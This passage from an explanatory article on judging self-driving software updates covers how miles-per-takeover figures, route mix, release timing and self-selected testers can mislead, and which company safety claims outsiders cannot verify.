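If the company had released an update on 1 April, it could have announced that miles per takeover had doubled, and by May that they had risen by 160%. Reporting city and highway driving separately would remove the false improvement in April, but not the one in May. By May, drivers trust the car more and may not take over when they should, so miles per takeover could rise while the risk also goes up.

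A change in routes can also make a policy look worse than it is. Motorhead notes that the share of city miles in Tesla's safety reports rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At the takeover rates in the example, that shift alone would reduce miles per takeover from 23.6 to 20.9.

A company can also change the routes deliberately. NHTSA (2026) records another Waymo recall, covering 3,791 vehicles whose software could let them drive into standing water on faster roads. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it restricted where and when the cars could drive in bad weather. These limits were a sensible precaution, but they would reduce flooding incidents even if the policy hadn't become better at handling water.

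**Release timing** can also distort the comparison between versions. If an update arrives at the start of summer, drier roads and longer days may account for some of the improvement. Randomly choosing which cars keep the old version, as in a robot fleet's staged rollout, would remove this effect, but drivers shouldn't know which version they have.

**Self-selected users** may not represent everyone else. The *openpilot 0.11* release notes cite a growing preference for the new driving mode among users of the project's nightly test version. These users chose to install unfinished software, so they may tolerate mistakes more than ordinary drivers do.

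Goff and colleagues measured the share of distance that 500 users drove with openpilot switched on over about two months. They avoided counting takeovers because people expect to take over from a driver-assistance system. The share was 48.1% with a policy trained in an older simulator and 52.5% with one trained in the learned simulator. People presumably use a better system more, but they also use it more as they get used to it or take longer highway trips.

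### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Tesla said in July 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead found three driverless Tesla crashes a month in federal reports from May to July, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable. Redactions in the federal records also limit what the public can learn about individual crashes (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). Outsiders also can't repeat Tesla's tests of new policies on old failures.

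Outsiders can see Waymo's citations and recalls, but not how many of the problems that the Critic flags are real, how many it misses, or how often retraining fixes one problem and causes another. The school-bus regression became public because the cars broke traffic laws in front of witnesses. A regression that only made the cars hesitate more at junctions might never appear in a public document.

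**Wayve**'s claim about American roads depends on the company's own measure of performance and its own choice of test routes.

Only Huawei, whose researchers worked on *World Engine*, has the simulator needed to check the 45.5% reduction in collisions. But the project's code and a dataset are public, so other researchers can repeat its experiments on a public driving benchmark.
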